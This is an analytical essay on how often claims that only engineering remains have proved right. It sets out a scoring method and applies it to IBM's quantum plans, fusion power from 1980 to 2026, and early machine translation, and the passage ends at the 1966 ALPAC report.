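# How often the claim that only engineering remains has held up in science

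## What it means to say that only engineering remains, and how to score the claim

Researchers, companies and funding agencies sometimes announce that the science of a problem is finished and that only engineering remains, meaning building the thing, making it bigger and paying for it. In June 2025, IBM's vice president of quantum operations, Jay Gambetta, said of large error-corrected quantum computers that "the science has been solved" and that scaling them up was now an engineering challenge (Live Science, *IBM will build monster 10,000-qubit quantum computer by 2029*).

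In October 2023, the AI company Anthropic wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models, the systems behind chatbots, was "engineering rather than science". That statement prompts a comparison with similar claims about fusion power, machine translation, the human genome, self-driving cars and protein folding, many of them old enough to check against what followed. The comparison is useful because a funder who believes the science is settled will pay for one large machine instead of many small experiments, and will expect a delivery date.

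### The parts of a claim

An only-engineering claim is a public statement that the science needed for a named goal is settled and that what remains is building, scaling or funding. The claim's target is the goal as the speaker named it at the time. Its diagnosis is the assertion that reaching the target requires no further scientific discovery. Many speakers also give a timetable, which is a date or a number of years for reaching the target.

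IBM's claim has all of these. Its target is Starling, a machine that would have 200 logical qubits and run 100 million quantum operations. A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a computer's bit. Physical qubits often make errors, so designers combine many of them into one reliable "logical" qubit; Starling would need about 10,000 physical ones. The diagnosis rests on a family of error-correcting codes in which each check involves only a few qubits, which reduces the number of physical qubits needed for each logical one. The timetable is 2029.

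In TechSpot's *IBM and Google say scalable quantum computers could arrive this decade*, Gambetta and Oskar Painter, who leads quantum hardware development at Amazon Web Services, both describe the remaining work as engineering but differ by decades on how long it will take. Gambetta expects to build the machine by the end of the decade, while Painter warns of a massive engineering effort that could take another 15 to 30 years. Some of that gap may come from different targets. Painter was talking about a practical quantum computer, and TechSpot says a machine with real industrial uses would need a million qubits or more, about a hundred times as many as Starling would have. Because people can make nearly the same claim about quite different goals, scoring it has to start with identifying the target.

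The claim is harder to score when the speaker used a loose word such as "solved" or "understood". The fair reading is what an informed listener would have understood at the time, without the qualifications the speaker added after things went wrong or the grander version newspapers made of it. When two equally natural readings lead to different scores, it is more honest to give both.

### Three kinds of feasibility

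The word "feasible" causes a good deal of confusion because it can mean scientifically, technically or commercially feasible. Anyone can show that getting fresh water from the sea is scientifically feasible by boiling a pan of seawater under a lid and tasting the drops that collect on it. Engineering feasibility requires a plant that can supply a town every day without clogging with salt. Commercial feasibility depends on whether the town would do better to lay a pipe to the nearest river, so even a plant that runs perfectly may not be commercially feasible.

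The same sequence appears in the National Research Council's *Controlled Nuclear Fusion* (1978), a report by an American expert group on whether fusion could become an energy source. Scientific feasibility meant producing plasma (gas so hot that its atoms lose their electrons) under conditions where fusion would release as much energy as the operators put in. Engineering feasibility meant building and successfully operating a reactor that produces power, with due regard for safety and the environment. Commercial feasibility meant a reactor that could compete on cost with other energy sources.

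Besides the break-even conditions, the group's definition of the scientific stage required that "scaling laws are well understood", meaning the rules by which a plasma's behaviour changes with size and temperature. A single success in a small apparatus was therefore not enough. Scaling is not a concern for the pan of seawater, because a bigger pan works like a small one. In other fields, the whole dispute is whether the bigger version behaves like the small one, and a speaker who calls the step up "just scaling" has assumed that it does.

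The claim that only engineering remains means that scientific feasibility is established and that existing knowledge is enough for the next stage. It covers price only if the speaker promised something about price. *Starpower*, the 1987 study of fusion by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, likewise stressed the distinction between technical and commercial success. If the target was a working device, one that nobody buys still meets it, but if the speaker promised cheap electricity, the electricity must also be cheap.

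### Telling science from engineering

The claim that only engineering remains holds up if the target was reached without any principle or discovery unknown when the claim was made. If one was needed, science remained, even if most of the daily work looked like engineering.

Philosophers have tried to define the boundary between science and engineering in general terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology* describes two early answers. Henryk Skolimowski in 1966 and Herbert Simon in 1969 held that scientists are concerned with how things are and engineers with how they ought to be. Mario Bunge thought the separation was less clear. He held that some of an engineer's theories are applications of scientific ones, but that others, about how to act on things and operate them, originate in applied research that uses scientific methods.

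In 1990, the aeronautical engineer Walter Vincenti sorted the knowledge used in engineering design into six categories, one of which is quantitative data. Designers need to know how a given material or component behaves in specific circumstances, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they often have to produce this data themselves because they can't get it from the sciences. Since engineers regularly learn new things in this way, every claim that only engineering remains would fail if any new knowledge counted against it.

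The claim that only engineering remains concerns only the principles and discoveries that a project could not do without. If the builders of a desalination plant measure how fast a certain steel corrodes in hot brine, they are doing engineering, even if nobody knew the figure before. But if every known metal fails within a week, by a process that no chemist has described, and the plant cannot be built until somebody works the process out, that work is science. In doubtful cases, it helps to ask whether the builders could have succeeded with unlimited money and time but only the principles known on the day of the claim. The answer is a judgement about something that never happened, so informed people will sometimes disagree.

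They will disagree even more because building things also leads to discoveries. Venkatesh Narayanamurti, Tolu Odumosu and Lee Vinsel argue this in *RIP: The Basic/Applied Research Dichotomy*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. They define discovery as the "creation of new knowledge and facts about the world" and invention as the creation of knowledge that results in a new tool, device or process for a specific purpose. They use a series of Nobel Prizes in physics to show how each leads to the other. William Shockley, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain had to invent a transistor to demonstrate the transistor effect. Researchers later developed layered semiconductors that improved lasers and fast circuits. Horst Stormer and Daniel Tsui used such layers to study electrons confined to a plane, and came upon what looked like particles with a third of an electron's charge.

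The steam engine is the older and more famous case. James Watt began contributing to it in the 1760s, but thermodynamics, the science of heat that explains the engine, was not well established until after 1850, according to an engineering-history series from the University of Houston. The series attributes the creation of thermodynamics largely to the engine.

These examples blur the boundary between science and engineering, but some are harder to score than others. Watt's engines ran without the theory, so he had no scientific gap to close before reaching the target. The fractional charges were a by-product, and nobody had needed them to make a better laser. The transistor is harder to score because the device and the effect it depended on arrived together. If someone had claimed shortly beforehand that a solid-state amplifier required only engineering, the claim would probably have failed.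 Software makes this problem worse, because a new algorithm is both a tool and a fact about what computers can do.

Whether the claim holds up can depend heavily on where the line between science and engineering is drawn. *Project Hindsight* (1969), from the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, traced 710 separate advances that had gone into twenty weapon systems and other pieces of military equipment. In at least three cases (the Bullpup missile, the C-141 cargo aircraft and the Lance missile), development began after someone gave an assurance that the necessary scientific and technological knowledge was in hand. The record of advances showed that these assurances "were not valid". For Lance, about 41 per cent of the advances came after development had started. Designers had extrapolated from past experience, and the more ambitious the system, the further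 they had to extrapolate.

All three assurances failed as given. But the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering attributed the trouble to extrapolations that created a need for further research in technology, and it did not argue that the projects had needed a new scientific principle. Some of the assurances might have held up if they had covered only science. The Pentagon's broader standard is therefore the better one for judging whether a project will run into unpleasant surprises. The narrower standard is useful for judging whether the obstacle was of the kind that money and skilled builders can be relied on to overcome.

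The Pentagon's study also considered only contributions made after the Second World War. A rival study called TRACES followed innovations such as the video tape recorder and the electron microscope back as far as the 1850s. It classed about 70 per cent of the events behind them as research with no practical mission, which peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation, according to an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019). Looking further back turns up more science. Dating everything from the day of the claim avoids this problem, because whatever researchers had discovered by then counts as settled, even if they discovered it the week before.

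### The scores

The diagnosis gets one of four scores.

| Score | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Held | Builders reached the target as stated, on principles known at the time of the claim. |
| Held for a narrower target | On known principles, builders reached an easier or partial version of the target, and the rest stayed out of reach or took new science. |
| Failed because science remained | Success had to wait for a discovery that nobody had yet made, or the effort ran into a gap in knowledge that specialists could identify. |
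| Unresolved | Nobody has reached the target, and no missing discovery has come to light. |

The timetable gets a separate score of met, missed, still open, or void for a reason given below. Big projects run late for many reasons, including budgets, lawsuits and bad management, so lateness alone is weak evidence that the science was lacking. But a team that is thirty years late on a ten-year plan may well have misjudged what kind of problem it had.

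IBM's claim shows how the scoring would work. If Starling runs 100 million operations on 200 logical qubits in 2029, the diagnosis held and IBM met the timetable. If the same design gets there in 2036, the diagnosis still held but IBM missed the date. A machine that cannot get past 50 logical qubits would get the same score. If large arrays of qubits turn out to have an unknown kind of error that physicists must explain before IBM can finish the machine, the diagnosis failed. As of December 2026, the diagnosis is unresolved and the timetable is still open.

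Abandoned projects are hard to score. When a government cancels a machine because of its cost, nobody learns whether the builders would have run into a scientific obstacle, so the claim that only engineering remained is unresolved. It shouldn't count as a success, because it was never tested, or as a failure, because the project ended over money.

### Claims that depended on money

Speakers often attach a condition, such as that a plant will be working in twenty years if the project receives a specified amount of funding. Sometimes that funding never arrives. *De Finettian Logics of Indicative Conditionals* (Égré, 2020) uses a bet to explain how the philosopher and mathematician Bruno de Finetti handled such sentences. Suppose someone bets that C will happen if A does. They win if A and C both happen, and lose if A happens but C does not. If A never happens, the bet is off. The Stanford Encyclopedia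 of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* attributes the underlying idea, that a conditional with a false "if" part is void, to Frank Ramsey as well.

A timetable that depended on money that never came is void in this sense, and the claimant deserves neither credit nor blame for it. This applies only if the claimant stated the condition at the time, preferably with a sum or a named programme. A condition added afterwards doesn't change the score, because anyone whose project failed can say they would have succeeded with more money.

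The diagnosis that the science is settled can usually be scored even if the funding never arrives. If a speaker adds that a plant would take twenty years at a given budget, only that forecast depends on the money. Poorly funded researchers may slowly find out that the diagnosis was false, or other people may reach the target with money from elsewhere and show that it was true. Partial funding is the messiest case, because the date is void but whatever the smaller programme discovered still counts for or against the diagnosis.

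### The claim that a whole science is complete

In July 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson told an audience at the University of Chicago that most of the "grand underlying principles" of physical science had probably been established. His address, *Some of the Objects and Methods of Physical Science*, also cited an unnamed "eminent physicist" as saying that the future truths of physical science were "to be looked for in the sixth place of decimals". According to Physics World's *When physics was ‘made in the USA’*, Michelson wrongly believed the words were Lord Kelvin's. X-rays followed in 1895, radioactivity in 1896, the electron in 1897 and the quantum in 1900.

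Michelson's remark has become a standard warning against scientific complacency, somewhat unfairly. He had begun by saying that it is never safe to claim that physics has no more marvels in store. In a version printed in 1903, he stated more bluntly that the fundamental laws "have all been discovered", but he still argued that finer measurement would reveal new facts and laws, as it had recently revealed a new element in the air. Michelson also did not speak for everyone. *When Science Went Modern* (Daston, 2016) describes scientists of the 1890s who felt that the rush of novelties was undermining even astronomy and physics.

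Michelson's judgement named no device or goal to score it against, so it was not an only-engineering claim, and its failure should not count against such claims. An only-engineering claim can be true when a field's fundamental laws are incomplete, and false when they are known. Physics was very far from complete when Watt improved the steam engine, but enough was known for the purpose. The National Research Council named the many instabilities of plasma as the main scientific limitation on fusion, though nobody expected overcoming them to require revising the laws of electromagnetism.

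## Fusion power: declared ready for engineering in 1980

### What a fusion reactor has to do

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as happens in the Sun. The easiest reaction to produce on Earth combines deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, to make a helium nucleus and a neutron. These fly apart with a total of 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy, millions of times what two atoms release in a chemical reaction. The neutron carries four-fifths of the energy.

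Nuclei repel each other because they are all positively charged, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which takes temperatures of around 100 million degrees Celsius. Even then, two approaching nuclei are about a thousand times more likely to scatter than to fuse, according to Stephen Dean's *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research* (2002). A reactor therefore has to hold its plasma together long enough for the nuclei to collide many times, which physicists call confinement. The leading device for this is the tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber wrapped in magnetic coils. Soviet physicists reported greatly improved confinement in tokamaks in the late 1960s. In the rival approach, inertial confinement, lasers or particle beams crush a pellet of fuel so quickly that it burns before it can fly apart.

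The usual measure of success is the gain, Q, which is the plasma's fusion power divided by the heating power put in. Breakeven, Q = 1, is a modest achievement because the neutrons have no charge and escape the magnetic field at once, leaving only the helium nuclei to heat the plasma. If operators put in 10 megawatts at Q = 1, the plasma produces 10 megawatts of fusion power. Only 2 of those megawatts stay in the plasma as heat, so it supplies a sixth of its own heating. At Q = 10 it supplies two-thirds. At ignition the plasma supplies all its own heat, so the operators can switch off the heaters and Q is infinite.

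Breakeven is also far too little to run a power station. Suppose that the heaters deliver roughly 40 per cent of the electricity they draw to the plasma, and that a turbine converts roughly 40 per cent of the plant's heat back into electricity. Heating the plasma with 10 megawatts then takes 25 megawatts of electricity, and at Q = 1 the plant gets 8 back. It needs a Q of a little over 5 just to power its own heaters.

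In the 1950s the British engineer John Lawson worked out how good the confinement has to be. Let n be the number of nuclei in a cubic metre of plasma, T the temperature in units of energy, and τ the confinement time, meaning the plasma's stored heat divided by the rate at which it loses heat. A cubic metre of plasma stores 3nT of heat and so loses 3nT/τ every second. In an even mixture of deuterium and tritium, the helium nuclei put back n²/4 × R × 3.5 MeV, where R is a measured quantity that says how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature. The plasma ignites when the two are equal, which gives

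nτ = 12T / (R × 3.5 MeV)

At about 170 million degrees, T is 15 thousand electronvolts and R is about 2.7 × 10⁻²² cubic metres per second, so nτ has to reach roughly 1.9 × 10²⁰. A typical tokamak plasma has 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, far thinner than air, and would have to hold its heat for about 1.9 seconds. Breakeven takes a sixth of that, or about 0.3 seconds. (Losses to X-rays, which this sum ignores, raise both figures somewhat.)

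### The declarations of 1980

In February 1980 the US Department of Energy asked Solomon Buchsbaum of Bell Laboratories to lead a review of its magnetic fusion programme. His panel concluded that the country was ready to explore "the engineering feasibility of fusion power", as Physics Today reported in *Tokamak ready for engineering test* (1980). The panel expected at least one of the large tokamaks then under construction to reach breakeven soon. It also thought physicists understood tokamak confinement well enough to extrapolate to an ignited plasma. It wanted the Fusion Engineering Device, a machine costing about a billion dollars, built within the decade.

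The panel was more cautious about everything beyond that machine. It did not know how many steps lay between a test facility and a commercial reactor, or whether anyone could build a safe and economically attractive one. It also identified gaps in the physics. Electrons carried heat out of tokamaks faster than theory could explain, and nobody had yet tested how the plasma as a whole behaved at high temperature and pressure. A second panel, led by Robert Hirsch of Exxon for a committee of the House of Representatives, was more optimistic. According to *Prospects for practical fusion power*, a conference paper from the advocacy group Fusion Power Associates, this panel concluded that fusion could be commercial before 2000 if the nation committed itself soon.

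In the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, Congress found that progress in fusion was "limited by the funds made available rather than technical barriers". The Act called for an engineering device with at least a burning plasma by 1990 and a demonstration plant at the turn of the century, though the plant did not have to compete on cost. To meet this timetable, funding was to rise by 25 per cent in each of the fiscal years 1982 and 1983 and to double within seven years, before inflation.

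President Carter signed the Act on 7 October. In his signing statement (1980), he called the experimental results "highly encouraging" and the Act a "reasonable approach". Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980) reports that the Department of Energy had opposed as unrealistic an earlier bill that called for a more ambitious test facility by 1987, but considered 1990 reasonable for the smaller device.

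Some of the Act's provisions fit poorly with its finding about money, because they make sense for a programme that still has scientific questions to answer. Congress ordered the Secretary of Energy to start or speed up research wherever "lack of knowledge" was limiting fusion, and to keep working on alternatives to the tokamak in case one of them proved better.

### Scientific feasibility in 1983

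Two and a half years later, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programmes for Congress, checked on progress. Its report, *Status Of DOE's Implementation Of The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983), stated that nobody had yet demonstrated the scientific feasibility of fusion. GAO put the requirements at about 100 million degrees Celsius and 3 × 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, held for at least a second. This nτ is larger than the one in the calculation above because nuclei fuse less readily at the lower temperature.

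Experimenters had come close to each of these figures, but not to all of them at once. Some machines had reached 80 million degrees with too little density and confinement, while others had nearly reached the density and confinement a reactor needs, but their plasma was too cold. To demonstrate feasibility, the Department of Energy planned to combine these conditions in the $314 million Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton and reach breakeven there in 1986. TFTR produced its first plasma in December 1982, more than two years after Congress had ruled out technical barriers.

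### Confinement under strong heating

Early tokamaks heated their plasma mainly by running an electric current through it. This works less well as the plasma gets hotter, because its electrical resistance falls, so a reactor needs other heaters, such as beams of fast atoms. When laboratories raised the beam power in the early 1980s, they found that the plasma held its heat less well. In 1984 Robert Goldston of Princeton fitted the results from several tokamaks with a rule in which the confinement time is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the heating power.

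That rule badly weakened the case for easy extrapolation. Near reactor temperatures, fusion power rises roughly as the square of the plasma's stored heat. Suppose operators quadruple the heating. If the confinement time stayed the same, the stored heat would also quadruple, fusion power would rise sixteenfold, and Q would quadruple. Under the square-root rule, the confinement time halves, so the stored heat only doubles, fusion power rises fourfold, and Q does not change. Adding heaters therefore could not bring a machine to breakeven, which would take a larger plasma, a stronger current or a better way of keeping the heat in.

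In February 1982 Fritz Wagner and his colleagues were heating the plasma in ASDEX, a tokamak at Garching in Germany, when it suddenly began to hold its heat about twice as long. They called this new state the high-confinement mode, or H-mode, and the ordinary state became the L-mode. In H-mode, turbulence dies down in a thin layer at the plasma's edge, and that layer acts as insulation. No theory had predicted H-mode, but designers of later tokamaks came to rely on it, including those of ITER, the international reactor now under construction in France.

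In 1980, fusion physics did not meet the National Research Council's 1978 test for readiness, which required well-understood scaling laws. The most important scaling law was about to get worse, and nobody yet knew the best remedy.

TFTR did not break even in 1986. That November, the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Report of the Technical Panel on Magnetic Fusion* (1986) put it at about a quarter of the equivalent of breakeven, a calculated figure because the machine was still running without tritium. After Princeton added tritium, TFTR peaked in 1994 at 10.7 megawatts of fusion power from about 40 megawatts of heating, a Q of about 0.27. The Joint European Torus (JET) in England reached 16 megawatts in 1997, with a Q between 0.6 and 0.7.

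The third large tokamak of that generation, Japan's JT-60, could not use tritium. After an upgrade, its operators reported an equivalent Q of 1.25 in 1998, but this too was a calculation of how a deuterium plasma would have performed with tritium added. All three machines that the Buchsbaum panel had in mind were built and run, but none produced as much fusion power as it took in.

### Whether money explains the delay

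Dean instead blames a "weak-willed government". In his account, experts had certified fusion as ready for engineering development more than twenty years earlier, but the government had refused to pay for it or manage it properly. Dean ran the magnetic confinement division at the Department of Energy in the 1970s and later led Fusion Power Associates, so he writes as an advocate, but he knows the programme from inside.

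The budget figures support much of this. GAO compared the path that Congress had set with what the programme received, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Path set by the Act | Actual funding | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 394 | 394 | none |
| 1982 | 493 | 451 | 8 per cent |
| 1983 | 616 | 466 | 24 per cent |

Dean is right that nobody ever carried out the Act. Funding soon fell further behind the path it set, which would have reached $788 million in 1988. By the Energy Research Advisory Board's figures, funding dropped from $468 million in 1984 to $346 million in 1987, a cut of 38 per cent after inflation. By 1983 the Department of Energy had dropped the Fusion Engineering Device and the demonstration plant, and planned a single test reactor somewhere between the two. Congress cut funding again in the 1990s, from $365 million in 1995 to $225 million in 1997, then ordered TFTR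 shut and took the country out of ITER for a time.

More money would have prevented some of the failures. Lack of funds led the department to halt construction of the Fusion Materials Irradiation Test Facility in Richland, Washington, which was meant to test which materials could survive the neutrons in a reactor. An official told GAO that the facility could have collected the necessary data in three to five years, and that doing so with the smaller neutron source still available would take 500 to 2,000 years. At Livermore in California, engineers finished a magnetic mirror, a large machine of another type that confines plasma in a long tube with strong magnets at each end. The department put it on standby after the acceptance tests, so nobody found out how well it would have worked.

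The cuts also delayed TFTR's preparations for tritium, but they don't explain well why it fell short of breakeven. By 1986 the machine had been built and had heated nuclei to over 200 million degrees. It was at about a quarter of breakeven according to a calculation that year, and it reached about a quarter in the actual tritium experiments eight years later. An earlier supply of tritium would probably have produced the same result sooner.

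Congress also could not have funded the discovery of the H-mode on a schedule, because nobody knew there was anything to look for. A better-funded programme with more machines might have found it earlier, or found something better. That is a good reason to fund research, but it also means that the programme still needed research. The advisory board also saw a need for research when it recommended immediate construction of the Compact Ignition Tokamak, a $300 million machine that the government never funded. The board called the behaviour of an ignited plasma the "final fundamental physics problem" in fusion, and hoped the machine would show whether such a plasma behaved unexpectedly.

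The funding argument is still popular. Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion research centre, writes in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that fusion was for decades "funded at a sub-critical level", and that the programme stagnated for lack of investment and "not because the physics was impossible". Both points may well be right. But the physics could have been possible and still not known, and Congress had ruled out any technical barriers.

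The 1980 timetable is void because Congress made it conditional in advance on specific funding, then did not provide the money. The diagnosis that fusion was ready for engineering gets the score "failed because science remained", since the effort ran into a gap in knowledge that the Buchsbaum panel had partly identified beforehand. The score could arguably be "unresolved", because confinement improves with size even in L-mode, and a government with unlimited money might have built a tokamak large enough to ignite. But nobody in 1980 could have said how large, because the scaling rule for strongly heated plasma was not yet known. The Buchsbaum panel's narrower forecast, that one of the machines under construction would reach breakeven, also failed, and the argument about size does not excuse it.

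### Forecasts since the 1980s

Fusion has a reputation for always being thirty years away. In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested this using 45 statements about how long fusion would take, collected from publications between 1986 and 2022. They fitted separate trends to the statements about a first demonstration plant and those about commercial power.

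They concluded that the joke is wrong and that fusion is getting closer. On a straight-line fit, the expected wait shrank by about 2.5 years per decade for a demonstration plant and about 4.3 years per decade for a commercial one, but neither trend is statistically significant. Curved fits matched the data better. They showed that forecasters were optimistic in the 1980s, least optimistic in the 2000s, when they expected commercial fusion to take 53 years, and more optimistic again after 2010. By the end of the period, the expected wait for a first plant was 17.8 years.

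The evidence is weak, partly because Takeda and colleagues counted jokes as forecasts. If an article mentioned the old quip that fusion is fifty years away, they recorded it as a prediction of fifty years, even if the writer was mocking the idea. They also acknowledge that their search was not systematic.

Even taken at face value, the trends are less encouraging than they sound, because if the wait shrinks by 2.5 years in a decade, the expected date still moves 7.5 years later. By these trends, the typical forecast thirty years earlier was 19.3 years, which ran out in about 2012. In 1980, assuming only that the American effort begun in 1951 would last as long again would have given a date of 2009, which was too early but closer than the date Congress set.

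### The position in late 2026

Fusion finally passed breakeven in December 2022, though not in a tokamak. At the National Ignition Facility in California, lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a target holding a fuel pellet, and the pellet released 3.15 megajoules, a gain of about 1.5. The result showed that a laboratory could ignite a pellet, but left most of what a power plant needs undemonstrated. The gain excludes the electricity used to run the lasers, which was roughly 300 megajoules, about a hundred times what the pellet released. A laser fusion plant would also have to repeat the shot several times a second, while the facility, built mainly for nuclear weapons research, fires a few times a day at most.

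The next candidate is SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Devens, Massachusetts. In July the company announced that it had raised $4 billion in total (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026), so it has less reason than the government programme of the 1980s to blame its funders. The company makes its case in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), a post on its own blog. Phil Snyder, its head of plasma physics, says SPARC has "some margin" because its design gain (Q) is above 10 and breakeven requires only 1. Brandon Sorbom, the chief science officer, recalls that outside plasma physicists expected the machine to pass Q = 1 and doubted only whether anyone could make the magnets. The company has since tested 13 of the main magnets.

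Shankland describes two routes to breakeven. Operators could run the magnets at their full 12.2 tesla and leave the plasma in L-mode, or use a weaker field and put the plasma in H-mode. Having both options protects against a surprise in either one. Both also depend on discoveries made after the 1980 claim. H-mode dates from 1982, and the magnets use high-temperature superconductors, which physicists discovered in 1986.

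This claim is much better founded than the one Congress made. It rests on four decades of measurements in strongly heated tokamaks, and the company tested the riskiest component before building the rest. But Shankland also writes that Q > 1 will prove the company has the core physics for ARC, its planned power plant, which goes too far. At Q = 1 the plasma supplies only a sixth of its own heat, so the experiment would reveal little about a plasma that mostly heats itself. A run at Q = 10 would be a far better test. In June, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) also announced five peer-reviewed papers as "validating the physics" of ARC, but nobody has built the plant, so the papers can only validate predictions about it.

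In August, Bob Mumgaard, the chief executive of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, said that SPARC was about 80 per cent complete (Trabish 2026, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*). The company expected to start it "in coming months", but by early December there was no public report that it had started.

Other projects are further off or less certain. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that ITER had six of the nine sections of its vacuum vessel in place by the end of July, with the last due in about a year. ITER now plans its first experiments with tritium for 2039, almost half a century after the date by which Congress wanted a burning plasma. *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reports that Helion, a private company worth $15.5 billion, has begun to hedge on when it will sell electricity.

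Even if SPARC succeeds, a power plant would still face two large problems, one of which is materials. In the early 1980s Lawrence Lidsky, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had worked on fusion for about twenty years, accepted that physicists might well get deuterium and tritium to burn. But he argued that the neutrons would damage the reactor and make it radioactive, and that the result would be so large, complex and unreliable that "no one will want it".

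Weston Stacey (1999), in *Commentaries on Criticisms of Magnetic Fusion*, answered that the worst damage is confined to the innermost few centimetres of the structure. Stainless steel there would need replacing about once a year, while parts more than half a metre from the plasma would last the life of the plant. Better alloys would need replacing less often. Stacey still thought the problem needed substantial research. Settling it would take an intense neutron source of the kind cancelled at Richland, and none is operating yet.

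The other problem is the supply of tritium fuel, which has a half-life of about twelve years and hardly exists in nature. A plant producing a gigawatt of fusion power would burn about 56 kilograms of tritium a year, more than the world's civilian stock. It would have to breed its own by surrounding the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when it absorbs a neutron. Each fusion reaction uses one tritium nucleus and releases one neutron, but some neutrons are inevitably lost, so designers add materials such as beryllium or lead that release two neutrons when struck by one.

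The nuclear reactions are well known, but nobody has yet run a fusion machine that breeds as much tritium as it burns. Commonwealth Fusion Systems joined a British research programme on the problem in July, as it announced in *CFS named first international partner in UKAEA's LIBRTI programme* (2026). If careful design and known alloys solve both problems, they will have been engineering problems all along. Nobody knows yet whether they will, so the claim that fusion power now needs only engineering is unresolved. The smaller claim about SPARC will also be unresolved until the machine runs.

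## Machine translation: the 1954 demonstration and the 2018 claim of human parity

Nobody has finished a fusion power plant, so nobody can yet list everything the 1980 claim left out. We can check claims about machine translation more fully, because computers now translate many kinds of text well and we can identify the discoveries that made this possible.

### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed English translations. Léon Dostert, who ran Georgetown University's language institute, had arranged the experiment with IBM. His colleague Paul Garvin devised the linguistic rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM programmed them.

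In *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, Hutchins reconstructed how the system worked. Its dictionary had 250 entries, with stems and endings often entered separately, and gave each entry at most two English equivalents. It held only the vocabulary needed for the sixty or so sentences Dostert and Garvin had chosen. Most of these came from organic chemistry and repeated a few patterns, such as "They produce alcohol out of potatoes". They included no questions, negatives or sentences with more than one clause.

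Each entry also carried code numbers. The first told the program which of six rules to apply. The others were clues for the rules attached to neighbouring words. One rule swapped two words, one simply copied the English equivalent, and the rest chose between two equivalents according to the codes on the word before or after. This is how the program handled *Vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*:

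| Russian item | English equivalents | What the program checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | nothing | magnitude |
| ugl- | coal / angle | the next item has code 222 | angle |
| -a | of / (blank) | the item before lacks code 23 | "of", placed before "angle" |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | nothing | is determined |
| otnoshyenyi- | relation / the relation | the next word has code 25 | the relation |
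| -yem | by | the item before lacks code 23 | "by", placed before "the relation" |
| dlyin- + -i | length + of | the stem lacks code 23 | of length |
| dug- + -yi | arc + of | the stem lacks code 23 | of arc |
| k | to / for | the next item has code 221 | to |
| radyius- | radius | nothing | radius |
| -u | to / (blank) | "k" has code 23 | (blank) |

The computer printed "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius", which is stiff but correct.

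Some of these steps reflect real Russian grammar. The words for "angle" and "coal" take different endings here, so the ending is a reliable guide to the meaning. Others worked only because Garvin had assigned the codes to suit his sentences. The verb *yavlyayetsya* came out as "appears" after "Vladimir" and as "constitutes" after "law" because he had given those two nouns different codes. This produced the intended "Vladimir appears for work late in the morning", but the same rules would have translated a sentence meaning that Vladimir is an important factor as "Vladimir appears an important factor".

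In IBM's *701 Translator* (1954), the press release for the event, Dostert said that his team considered it "definitely established" that electronic translation was feasible. He estimated that translating scientific and technical literature in general might take as many as a hundred rules. He said that in five years, or perhaps three, translation by computer "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". But he warned that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English one out at the other. *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator* (Plumb, 1954), a front-page story in the New York Times, reported that IBM planned to build a special translating machine on the same schedule. Ubell (1954) reported in the New York Herald Tribune that Dostert also expected machines that could read printed text within three to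 five years.

Dostert called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk" of electronic translation, after the place where the Wright brothers first flew. The comparison assumes that the demonstration used the principles on which later systems would be built, as the Wrights' tiny, fragile aeroplane flew and steered on the same principles as later aircraft. But Garvin's codes could not be scaled up to a whole language. Hutchins notes that Georgetown's own research over the following years refuted Dostert's claim that the codes were generally valid.

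### The box in the pen

In 1951 MIT appointed the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel to study machine translation, making him the first person anywhere to hold such a post. He convened the field's first conference the next year. By 1960 he had concluded that one of the field's main goals, fully automatic translation of high quality, was impossible. He argued for this in an appendix to a survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a very short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it.

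"Pen" here means a playpen. A translator into French has to know this, because French has different words for a writing pen and a playpen. The grammar of the sentence and the words around "pen" fit both meanings. A reader picks the right one by knowing roughly how big toy boxes, fountain pens and playpens are. A computer would need that knowledge too, and Bar-Hillel thought it absurd to suppose that anyone could supply it. It would take a universal encyclopedia, and the facts people know are in a sense infinite, since they can always infer more.

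The first half of this argument correctly identified a gap in the machine's knowledge that the approach of 1954 could not fill. Adding to the six rules would not have helped with the word "pen" if every rule could consult only codes on nearby words. In the second half, Bar-Hillel concluded too quickly that nobody could supply the missing knowledge. He assumed that somebody would have to write the facts down for the machine, an assumption he had little reason to question in 1960.

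### The ALPAC report

By the mid-1960s American agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation, and they asked the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, to evaluate the results. Its 1966 report, *Language and Machines*, found that machine translation was slower, more expensive and lower in quality than human translation.

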